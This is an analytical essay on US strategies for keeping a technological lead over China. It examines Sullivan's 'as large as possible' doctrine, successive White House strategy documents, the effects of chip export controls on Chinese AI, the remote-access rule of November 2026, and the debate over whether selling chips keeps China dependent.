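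Sullivan's stated reason, which has some force, was the "foundational nature" of these technologies. A missile needs guidance chips of a certain quality, and once a rival has enough of them, a longer American lead in chips does little to weaken the missile. AI developers, however, can use almost any amount of compute, so each further improvement that a rival cannot buy leaves it further behind. But a rival can make up for older chips by using more of them, so a two-generation lead in chip quality may be a much smaller lead in total computing power.

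Officials pursuing a two-generation lead can judge whether a control has done enough, but Sullivan's goal of a lead "as large as possible" gives them no point at which to stop. Any control that lengthens the lead qualifies, however little it adds and whatever its drawbacks. Sullivan did not discuss how controls might affect American companies' sales or China's efforts at self-reliance. Those effects matter even to someone who cares only about the lead, because controls can shrink it as well as lengthen it. The largest possible lead may therefore require fewer controls than the government could impose.

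He cited Russia as evidence that controls could do more than prevent transfers. American and allied restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, he said, so controls could be "a new strategic asset" that imposed costs on adversaries and weakened their forces over time. Russia is a poor guide to China, which has a large chip industry and more money to replace imports. Russia's use of dishwasher chips also shows that a determined buyer can find substitutes, even if they are worse.

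Restriction was only one of the four parts of Sullivan's strategy, alongside investment, scientific talent and cooperation with allies. The investment included $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, which he said was more than the Manhattan Project cost in real terms. He argued that the easiest way to secure talent was for the United States to remain the place where the world's best scientists most wanted to work, which he called "America's superpower". Advocates of running faster could have accepted most of the speech, except for the few sentences on chips that people remember.

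### "Small yard, high fence"

In October 2022, and again in a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan described the policy as "small yard, high fence". The government would strictly control only a few technologies and leave the rest of the trade with China alone. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, had used a similar image in 2010, when he argued for higher walls around fewer items.

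In the slogan, the size of the yard is the number of technologies under control, and the height of the fence is how firmly the government keeps a rival out of them. The September speech was about how large a lead to seek. A country could seek the largest possible lead in advanced chips and still sell China everything else. Sullivan seems to have meant this, since he applied his phrase about the lead only to "certain technologies" and promised measures tailored to national security.

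Pursuing a maximal lead in one technology tends to enlarge the yard, the set of technologies under control. To keep a rival from making advanced chips, a government must control the machines that print circuits, then the parts and software for those machines, then the engineers who service them. To keep the rival from using such chips, it must also consider subsidiaries abroad, resellers and rented compute. The more foundational a technology is, the more civilian activity depends on it, so controls on a single technology can cover a great deal of trade. In May 2024, Harrell (2024), a former White House official under Biden, described the chip controls to a congressional commission as an "increasingly comprehensive" campaign, and he wanted a more comprehensive strategy for limiting technology flows between the United States and China.

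Some experts doubted that controls could be limited to a small yard of technologies. A National Academies committee argued in 2022 that picking out specific, narrow technologies for control was no longer valid, because most modern applications run on integrated platforms shared worldwide. Trump's officials had similarly observed in 2017 that innovation does not divide neatly into sectors, but they took this as a reason to protect the whole innovation base, while the committee took it as a reason to rely less on restriction. The 700-page list that grew out of the Bucy report suggests that officials find it easier to add technologies to a list than to keep it short.

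The China and technology chapters of the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022), published in October, referred to "maintaining an enduring competitive edge" over China but used neither the slogan nor the phrase about the largest possible lead. The Biden administration planned to invest at home, align with allies and compete with China. It argued that the government had to invest where private industry had not, because markets alone had not responded to rapid technological change, supply disruptions or Chinese subsidies. It based controls on the principle that competitors must not exploit American and allied technology to undermine American and allied security. It also promised new screening of American investment abroad and stronger versions of the older tools.

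The Biden administration's strategy documents were also the most explicit about engagement. The administration proposed working with China on climate, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, illegal drugs, food shortages and the world economy, but did not list AI. It also sought better crisis communications and eventually formal arms control. Biden's officials refused to make concessions elsewhere in return for cooperation, but acknowledged that some in Beijing expected them. They did not say how they would handle this disagreement. If China did insist on concessions, a policy of denying it as much chip technology as possible would make cooperation on shared risks harder to get.

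### From safety to dominance

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, the first of these documents to treat safety as part of the lead. Its goals were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and for US defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly within set limits. When Sullivan presented it, he argued that clear rules would speed up adoption, because officials are cautious when they are unsure of the rules. Biden directed intelligence agencies to help protect AI developers from espionage, and made it a national security priority to ease the way for foreigners skilled in AI to work in the United States. He also asked the State Department for a strategy on international AI norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors. Three months later his administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would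 have rationed advanced chips among other countries as well.

The second Trump administration dropped the emphasis on safety as a source of advantage. In *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan explains more clearly than most of the other documents how a lead produces benefits. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, the United States leads when other countries build on American chips, models and software, and a lead in laboratories matters less if nobody abroad uses the products.

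The ecosystem argument supports more openness towards most of the world, so the administration promised to help American companies export complete AI systems to allies and to encourage open-weight models. Towards China, it wanted tighter enforcement of the chip controls and new limits on components for chipmaking machines. It also proposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and had nothing comparable to Biden's list of shared problems. The ecosystem argument does not justify giving up the Chinese market, which is a large part of any global ecosystem. The drafters needed a separate military argument for that, and they did not weigh the two arguments against each other.

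The White House set out the administration's broader position in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), dated November. Trump's officials wanted the United States to remain the world's most scientifically and technologically advanced country, and American technology and standards to "drive the world forward" in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. They also rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States. A country could dominate a technology without trying to dominate the world, so this does not quite contradict the Action Plan, but it leaves rivals unsure how much technological superiority Washington would consider enough.

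On openness, Trump's officials contradicted themselves more plainly. They named "our openness, transparency, trustworthiness" among the qualities that would make the United States other countries' first choice of partner, yet they refused to open the labour market "in the name of finding 'global talent' that undercuts American workers". The two passages are consistent only if openness covers goods, capital and customers but not people. Corson's panel and the National Academies committee had both counted the movement of scientists among the main reasons why an open country innovates faster. Trump's officials did not dispute this. Their objection concerned American workers rather than the size of the technological lead, and they did not estimate how many inventions the country would lose as a result. Their wording could also still admit foreigners who do not undercut American workers.

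The 2025 strategy was in some ways milder towards China than its predecessors. It said trade should be "balanced and focused on non-sensitive factors" and described a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing" as possible. It did not define "non-sensitive", so whoever wrote the rules would decide how wide a range of technologies to protect. It mentioned export controls once, in an offer of better access to American technology for countries that matched American controls.

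### Research security and mutual restraint

The most detailed of these documents is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress had required and the administration issued in August. It replaced the goal of a single national lead with different goals for different fields. It set a goal of "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, and of "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomous systems, weaker language than the Action Plan's. It also cut the list of critical technologies from twenty in 2020 to fourteen and matched each to particular military and homeland needs.

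They also considered which races to enter. They argued that if the United States has a cheap defence against a rival's new weapon, then instead of copying the weapon, it should develop systems that push the rival into spending on defence. In their view, it should also stay out of contests in which the rival can answer every American move at lower cost. The older argument about whether to slow a rival down or advance faster omits this choice and assumes that both countries are in the same race.

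Trump's officials made a case for engagement, writing that in some areas "cooperative mutual restraint" can deny competitors an advantage while saving American resources for higher priorities. They cited as precedents the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. Biden's officials had justified cooperation mainly by shared dangers, whereas Trump's presented restraint as a way to compete with fewer resources. That could make restraint easier for hawks to accept, but on these terms it appeals only where the United States does not expect to win with a reasonable commitment of resources. The officials named no new areas for restraint. They placed AI among the transformative technologies in which the country must lead, and wrote that resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress".

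The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Under the 2026 strategy, American forces stay ready to deter and defend in case others abandon an agreement. Staying ready uses up some of the money that restraint saves, and a rival could mistake it for cheating.

The officials wanted to protect research "without inhibiting the productivity and agility" of American science. They proposed automated vetting of grant applications, continuous monitoring of some funded projects, and a ban on fundamental research funding for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military firms. To offset the burden on scientists, they promised common reporting forms and shared information, so that researchers would not have to repeat the same disclosures for each agency. These measures might reduce paperwork, but they would not help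 a project that loses a good collaborator.

They also said that American research "remains open and is more secure" because of Trump's 2021 research security memorandum. They gave no figures for thefts prevented or collaborations lost, and without both there is no way to tell whether protection has slowed research.

The White House also promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. Nine months earlier, the administration had dismissed "global talent" as a pretext for undercutting American workers. Officials can reconcile the two positions by admitting a small number of exceptional scientists and refusing everyone else. Such a policy is hard to run well because many founders and inventors arrive as students, before anyone knows they are exceptional.

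### How far the documents explain themselves

In November 2025, the Trump administration defined a strategy as a plan that "explains the essential connection between ends and means". This definition is a good test, and the table shows how it applies to all nine texts.

| Document | Lead it seeks | What it restricts | What it keeps open | Dealings with the competitor | Link from means to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
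| White House, 2017 | "Preserve our lead" | Theft, investment, some visas | Recruitment of talent | Fair, reciprocal trade | Argued for theft only |
| White House, 2020 | First place in top-priority fields | Adds exports and research security | Work with foreign researchers | None proposed | One sentence, on intellectual property |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Two generations in chips | Chipmaking equipment, investment | Skilled immigration | Nuclear commitments | Argued: AI depends on chips |
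| Sullivan's speech, 2022 | As large as possible in foundational technologies | Chips, investment both ways | Skilled immigration | Not discussed | One premise, no account of side effects |
| White House, 2022 | "Enduring competitive edge" | Exports, investment both ways | Talent, trusted data flows | Climate, health, arms control | Argued for investment, asserted for controls |
| AI memorandum, 2024 | Lead in safe and trustworthy AI | Access to AI developers' secrets | Skilled immigration | Guidance to follow | Argued: clear rules speed adoption |
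| AI Action Plan, 2025 | "Unquestioned" dominance | Chips, chipmaking components | Open-weight models, sales to allies | Counter China in world bodies | Argued for exports to allies |
| White House, 2025 | Most advanced country; US standards | Sensitive trade, theft | Other trade, capital markets | Mutually advantageous trade | Mostly asserted |
| White House, 2026 | Varies by field | Research funding, investment, exports, data | Research, "top-tier" talent | Mutual restraint in some areas | Argued for choice of race, asserted for research security |

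Officials of both parties explained investment better than restriction. They could say how a research grant or a factory subsidy adds to American capacity. On controls, they usually argued that the government should deny American technology to a rival because the rival benefits from it, which is an argument about spillovers alone. None of the White House strategies contains an estimate of how much a control would extend a lead or slow American firms.

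Officials might leave the argument out of a public strategy for several reasons. Some of the evidence is secret, and a president has little to gain from publishing a policy's drawbacks. A public strategy is also partly a signal to allies, companies and rivals, who respond to firm language. But these reasons do not show that officials had made the argument in private.

### Democracies against autocracies

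The description of the rivalry also changed over these years. In 2017 Trump's officials called America's various conflicts "fundamentally contests between those who value human dignity and freedom and those who oppress". By 2020 they wanted to lead a coalition of countries with "open, democratic, and market-oriented values". The AI commission went further and described the competition in AI as "also a values competition", as quoted in the digest *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021). One of the commission's officials told Reuters, in a report The Financial Express carried, that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world.

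The commission argued for controls partly because advanced chips run facial recognition and other surveillance tools, which a rival government could use to harm its own citizens even if its military never used the chips. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will want to deny rivals more than military technology and will see little point in a fixed two-generation lead, because a chip two generations old can still run a surveillance camera.

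The framing was strongest in the 2022 strategy, where Biden's officials devoted a section to "the competition between democracies and autocracies". They wrote that the two systems were competing to show which could best deliver for its people and the world. But they added almost immediately that some non-democracies supported the same international rules, that other countries disliked the idea of rigid blocs, and that the United States did not need to remake every government in its own image. These qualifications were practical, because Washington wanted help from countries such as Singapore, Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies, which a strict test of democracy would have excluded.

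The second Trump administration's Action Plan calls for open models "founded on American values", whereas earlier administrations had usually written of democratic values. The administration's November 2025 strategy promises to seek good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change". The strategy still discusses democracy, but mainly in relation to allies. It accuses several European governments of subverting democratic processes, and discusses China in terms of trade, theft and military balance.

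A rivalry over interests is easier to negotiate than one over systems of government. If the United States objects to China's behaviour, a change in that behaviour can in principle justify more trade or a joint limit on some weapon. If it objects to China's system of government, no concession short of a new regime would be enough, and any technology sold to Beijing helps the wrong side. The newer framing, which emphasises interests, therefore leaves more room for engagement. It also makes controls easier to trade away for concessions on other issues, which worries people who think the controls are necessary for security. And it removes one reason smaller democracies had for joining in when controls cost their own companies sales.

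The change is clearest in how the two Trump administrations described their goals for technology standards. In 2020 the White House wanted worldwide standards that "reflect democratic values and interests", while in 2026 it wanted standards that "enable rather than hinder U.S. competitiveness".

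## Have chip controls slowed China's AI?

None of the White House strategies estimated how much an export control would add to the American lead. The chip controls that began in October 2022 are the best candidate for such an estimate, because outsiders can count chips and test models. They have found that the US leads China by a very wide margin in computing power and a much smaller one in model performance, but it is hard to tell how much of either lead the controls caused.

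### How denial works

Training a leading AI model and running it for users takes a great deal of compute, which requires tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. The supply of these chips has three choke points, because only a few companies can design them, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and its factories depend on machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

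Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, said in an interview with Schneider and Zhang (2022), *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, that older controls mostly covered items with an identifiable use in a weapon, such as electronics hardened against radiation. The 2022 rule applied several steps earlier in the supply chain, because modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need particular machines, software and engineers. Wolf conceded that the great majority of uses for the newly controlled items were commercial.

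The government had already tried to stop only military buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the centres bought them through shell companies and went on building some of the world's fastest machines. In 2022 the Biden administration therefore stopped trying to separate civilian customers from military ones, and used four choke points at once:

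- **Finished chips.** Sellers needed a licence for any chip that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal.
- **Design software.** Three companies with most of their staff in the United States dominate the software for laying out chips. Factories anywhere in the world that relied on American software or machines could no longer make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.
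- **Manufacturing equipment.** China could not buy American machines for making logic chips, which do the calculating, at about 16 nanometres or better (a smaller number means a newer process). Similar limits applied to memory chips.
- **Components.** American firms could not supply the parts that China would need to build such machines itself.

The last three controls protect the first. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, and banning those sales alone would have sent its customers' money to Chinese chip designers, who could have used it to catch up. The administration hoped the other three controls would leave those designers unable to get their chips made, even with plenty of customers.

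### Redesigned chips and revised rules

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and data-link speed, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the calculating speed alone. Its A800, which went on sale in late 2022, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600 and was otherwise almost the same chip. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the newer H100. For about a year, Chinese developers could legally buy chips nearly as good for training as the best American ones.

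The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that companies could not get around the limit by selling more, smaller chips. BIS controlled more types of chipmaking equipment too and, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, extended the equipment licence requirement to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates much more slowly but runs trained models well because it has fast memory. The US government later licensed sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200.

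In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security again revised its rules for chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The most important addition was a restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, so it was an obvious choke point, but China had been able to buy it freely for more than two years after the first rule.

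### The gap in chips

Chinese companies own roughly a twentieth of the world's AI compute, or a tenth counting smuggled chips. China's own factories could not have supplied even that. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia will therefore produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

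China's data centres are also smaller. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The equipment controls have worked unevenly. In 2022 CSIS called them devastating and thought that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, might have to slow or halt its best production lines. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres or better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Those chips are well past the controls' 16-nanometre limit. SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, and before the controls began, China had been buying equipment far faster than it needed. The ban on the newest lithography machines has been more effective.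 Without them SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, which is the main reason each Huawei chip is slower.

Memory is now the tightest limit on how many AI chips China can make. Huawei's production of Ascend chips, in SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, would use less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, so SMIC could make many more of the logic chips they contain. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the key bottleneck in Huawei's production. If so, the control on HBM added in December 2024 restricts China's output of AI chips more than the original limit on logic chips does.

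Chinese suppliers' growing market share makes China look more independent, but the country still cannot get enough AI chips, and the shortage could be severe. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to 34% in the first half of 2026, and Huawei's had reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese suppliers together had passed half of the market. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

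### The gap in models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind American models in April 2026, while DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as good as American models that were two months old. The estimates differ so much because the gap depends on the test. On a public test of scientific knowledge, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. Across all the tests, CAISI's scale implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4.

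Other measurements suggest a smaller or shrinking US lead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag may now be shorter than CAISI's estimate, although Epoch AI was not comparing countries.

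### DeepSeek as a test

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Opponents of the chip controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, and perhaps had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters replied that the controls had barely begun to take effect.

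R1 was close to the frontier. It scores 139 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, and 143 for o1, released one month earlier. R1 was also much more capable than GPT-4, from 2023, though it took only about a fifth of the computing operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after R1, took almost ninety times as many operations to train as R1 and scored about the same. Looking only at training compute somewhat overstates R1's efficiency, because R1 does more computing each time it answers a question. But opponents of the controls were right that good methods can replace a great deal of compute, and export controls on chips do not stop people from learning methods.

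Supporters were right that R1 was a poor test of a strict control. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. R1 therefore shows what a skilled company could do with chips that the first rule failed to block. The widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier experiments, which use a lot of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

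Companies with more chips can also train models about as efficiently as DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that matched R1's score with only slightly more training compute. A company that can use the same methods on ten times as many chips still has an advantage.

DeepSeek then fell further behind. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch index, about the same as a Google model from eight months earlier. R1 had been about four months behind by the same measure. Alibaba had also come within about four months of the frontier in July 2025, with a score of 145, but later models that year from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about the same. The best American score, meanwhile, rose from 147 in April to 154 in November. A shortage of compute could produce this pattern, but so could a few strong American releases in a row. On most measures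 Chinese models gained ground again in 2026, so both sides of the debate had made too much of a single model.

### How chips got through

Smuggled chips may account for about a third of the compute in China. Smugglers are hard to catch because the Commerce Department has few inspectors abroad, and a server inspected in a Malaysian data centre can be somewhere else a month later.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. In 2025 American officials were examining whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls, while Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. According to a headline in The Information, long-standing ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who runs Megaspeed, enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia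 chip sales to China.

The Megaspeed case is difficult partly because the law treated similar arrangements very differently. Moving the chips to China without a licence was smuggling, but it was generally legal for a Chinese company to rent time over the internet on chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, even though it could train much the same model either way.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's plan for rationing chips worldwide, and some sellers may have concluded that they no longer needed licences for such sales. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips this way. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)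 issued guidance that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent needed licences wherever they were, and that this requirement predated Biden's plan.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government filed a rule against renting advanced chips in other countries to Chinese companies, effective three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as bringing remote use into line with existing controls on chip shipments. BIS, which still has to enforce the rule, disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. That surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who knew of no earlier BIS rule with outside authors (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

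The rule formally controls the movement of chips, not the rental of computing time. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers later, or if the American chips are built into a foreign product.

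The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so Chinese customers can use the equivalent of about 760 H100s before the rule applies. That is a little over a third the size of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, and far smaller than a frontier model needs now. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run among several small sites. A Chinese company could still rent small clusters in separate places to run experiments or finished models.

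Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government seems to be relying on their need for the next generation of American chips, since it cannot easily take back the ones they have. The law firm Morrison Foerster called some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them. The government also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the customer is headquartered in the United States.

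Moonshot expects that losing all overseas compute would at least double the six months between its major releases, according to unnamed insiders cited by The Business Times. Doubling the interval would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, so its average lag would grow by about three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. China's overall lag would grow by less if other companies released models in between. Moonshot may also find other compute, or have reasons to exaggerate the damage. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

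### How much did the controls cause?

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had, or how good its models would be, without the controls. Chinese companies bought nearly all of their AI chips from Nvidia in 2022, and without the controls they would surely have bought many more. But American companies would probably still be well ahead in compute, because they spend so much. Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion (Caixin Global, 2026). The controls therefore explain only part of the compute gap.

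The model gap is even harder to attribute. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, so it can't be used to compare the gap before and after the controls. Chinese developers also learned from published research, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Analysts also gave Osmonbekov other explanations, including greater efficiency (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026).

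Weak enforcement also makes it harder to judge whether chip controls work. A small effect could mean that denying chips does little, or that the United States never really denied them. Chinese companies had access to the A800 and H800 for a year, and later to chips through smuggling, overseas data centres and licensed sales. A small effect so far would therefore not prove that tighter controls would fail too. But companies kept finding new loopholes for four years, and anyone who argues that better enforcement is enough has to explain why the next one would be smaller.

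Stockpiles also delay the controls' effect. AI chips remain useful for several years, so an H800 bought in 2023 can still train models in 2026, and chipmaking machines last much longer. Wolf described a dilemma for officials, since companies rush to buy whatever they expect the government to ban. The Biden administration put parts of the 2022 rule into force immediately, probably for this reason, but it could not prevent buying before the later revisions.

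A rough calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Suppose that developers at the frontier use four times as much compute each year, and that better methods make each unit of compute go three times as far. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower that knows the same methods but has less compute is behind by

lag in years = log(*R*) / log(12)

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. If the leader has ten times as much compute, the lag is about eleven months. If it has five times as much, the lag is about eight months.

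Each halving of the follower's compute adds a little over three months to its lag. Even if the controls had cut Chinese compute in half, the effect would be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from 141 to 147, a range equal to about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

The growth rates are assumptions, and a country can lag somewhat less than the formula implies if it concentrates its chips on one training run. But the calculation shows how a large gap in compute can coexist with a small gap in models. It also suggests that the controls have probably delayed China's best models by months rather than years.

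Chip controls may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the quality of its best models. A country with a tenth of the compute can run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model, whether for businesses, hackers or researchers. Benchmarks that compare each country's best model don't measure this. Chinese developers can recover some of the difference by making their models cheaper to run, as DeepSeek has. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

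### What would count as success?

Officials gave different reasons for the controls. The controls failed if the aim was to keep China from making advanced chips at all, as CSIS inferred in 2022, because SMIC has produced chips at 7 nanometres. If the aim was only to buy time, as the Bucy task force had wanted in the 1970s, the right measure is how much later China reaches a capability than it would have without controls.

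The value of a delay depends on the technology. Three months could matter a great deal for a model that finds flaws in software, because American companies could use the same kind of model to find and repair them first. It would matter much less for a weapon that takes ten years to develop and buy. A government that wants to slow a rival should therefore name the capability it wants to delay and say what it will do in the meantime.

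For chip controls to succeed, the delay they cause also has to last. A policy that holds China back by three months today could still fail if it leads China to build a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers, years before it otherwise would have.

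## Does selling to a rival keep it dependent, or does refusing to sell speed up its own industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the chip controls are already helping China build an industry of its own. He would keep the newest chips for American customers and sell China older ones. His case rests on three premises, and a reader can accept one without the others:

- Sales tie Chinese developers to American software, because programmers who learn to use Nvidia's chips keep writing for them.
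- Bans hand Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue that Nvidia would otherwise have won.
- If China depends on American chips, Washington gains leverage that it can use later.

Huang talks more about software and customers than about leverage. Macchiavelli addresses leverage more directly, calling export controls a "self-inflicted wound" for a country that wants leverage over China, because they make China more independent.

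If Huang won the argument, Nvidia would earn a great deal from sales to China, whether or not they kept China dependent. In 2025 he complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, and ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, also holds that the controls have sped up China's drive for self-reliance.

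### Do sales tie developers to American software?

Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's own tools and code libraries. In April 2026 Huang defended his position in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers were in China and that the open-weight models they published ran best on American hardware. He argued that if those developers moved to Huawei's chips, their models would run best on Huawei's chips, giving customers in Africa or the Middle East a reason to buy them too.

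Patel doubted that software makes customers so dependent on one supplier. He noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Chinese companies built competing cars and phones even though Tesla and Apple had sold excellent ones in China for years. Huang answered that a driver can change brands in a day but a programmer cannot. He pointed to x86 and ARM, two processor designs that have lasted because so much software depends on them.

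Switching away from Nvidia's CUDA software is easier for a leading AI company, which can assign a team of engineers to adapt its code, than for a university or a small firm, which will usually take whatever works. Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips, partly because of the software, which supports Huang's claim that the tie exists. But the tie has lasted through four years of controls, so it does not seem to require unrestricted sales. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips also use CUDA.

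The tie is also weaker in a country whose government can tell companies what to buy. Programmers' habits make switching harder there, but they don't prevent it.

### Do bans build up Chinese chipmakers?

Huang's favourite precedent is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he recalled that policymakers thought they had isolated Huawei in China. Huawei had a billion phone users to itself there, grew by serving them, and then exported its equipment. He expects the same to happen with AI chips. He said China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its competitors would match them in about five years, though few industries keep doubling for that long.

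There is some evidence that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Their combined share of the domestic AI chip market has passed half, and in May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

Girishankar and Borman reply that Beijing wanted this industry anyway, citing "Made in China 2025" and the 14th Five-Year Plan. The first is the better evidence because it dates from 2015. China adopted the second in 2021, after Washington had restricted sales to Huawei, so it may partly have been a response. Neither plan rules out Huang's view, because controls could speed up a policy that already existed. The 5G precedent has a similar weakness. It shows that a protected home market can produce a strong exporter, but Beijing can protect its home market without American help.

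Huawei is short of memory and cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Because it already sells every chip it makes, an American chip sold in China adds to the country's total compute instead of replacing a Chinese chip. Over several years, a ban on American chips could still help Huawei, since guaranteed customers would make it easier to raise money for new factories.

Huang has weakened his own case by saying that China is doing well without Nvidia. In a July 2025 interview on Chinese state television, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), he said that China's AI would keep advancing without the company. In May 2026 he said that China had all the chips it needed and so did not need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If that is true, there is little dependence left to preserve. The essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast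 With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* says that he "tries to have many things both ways".

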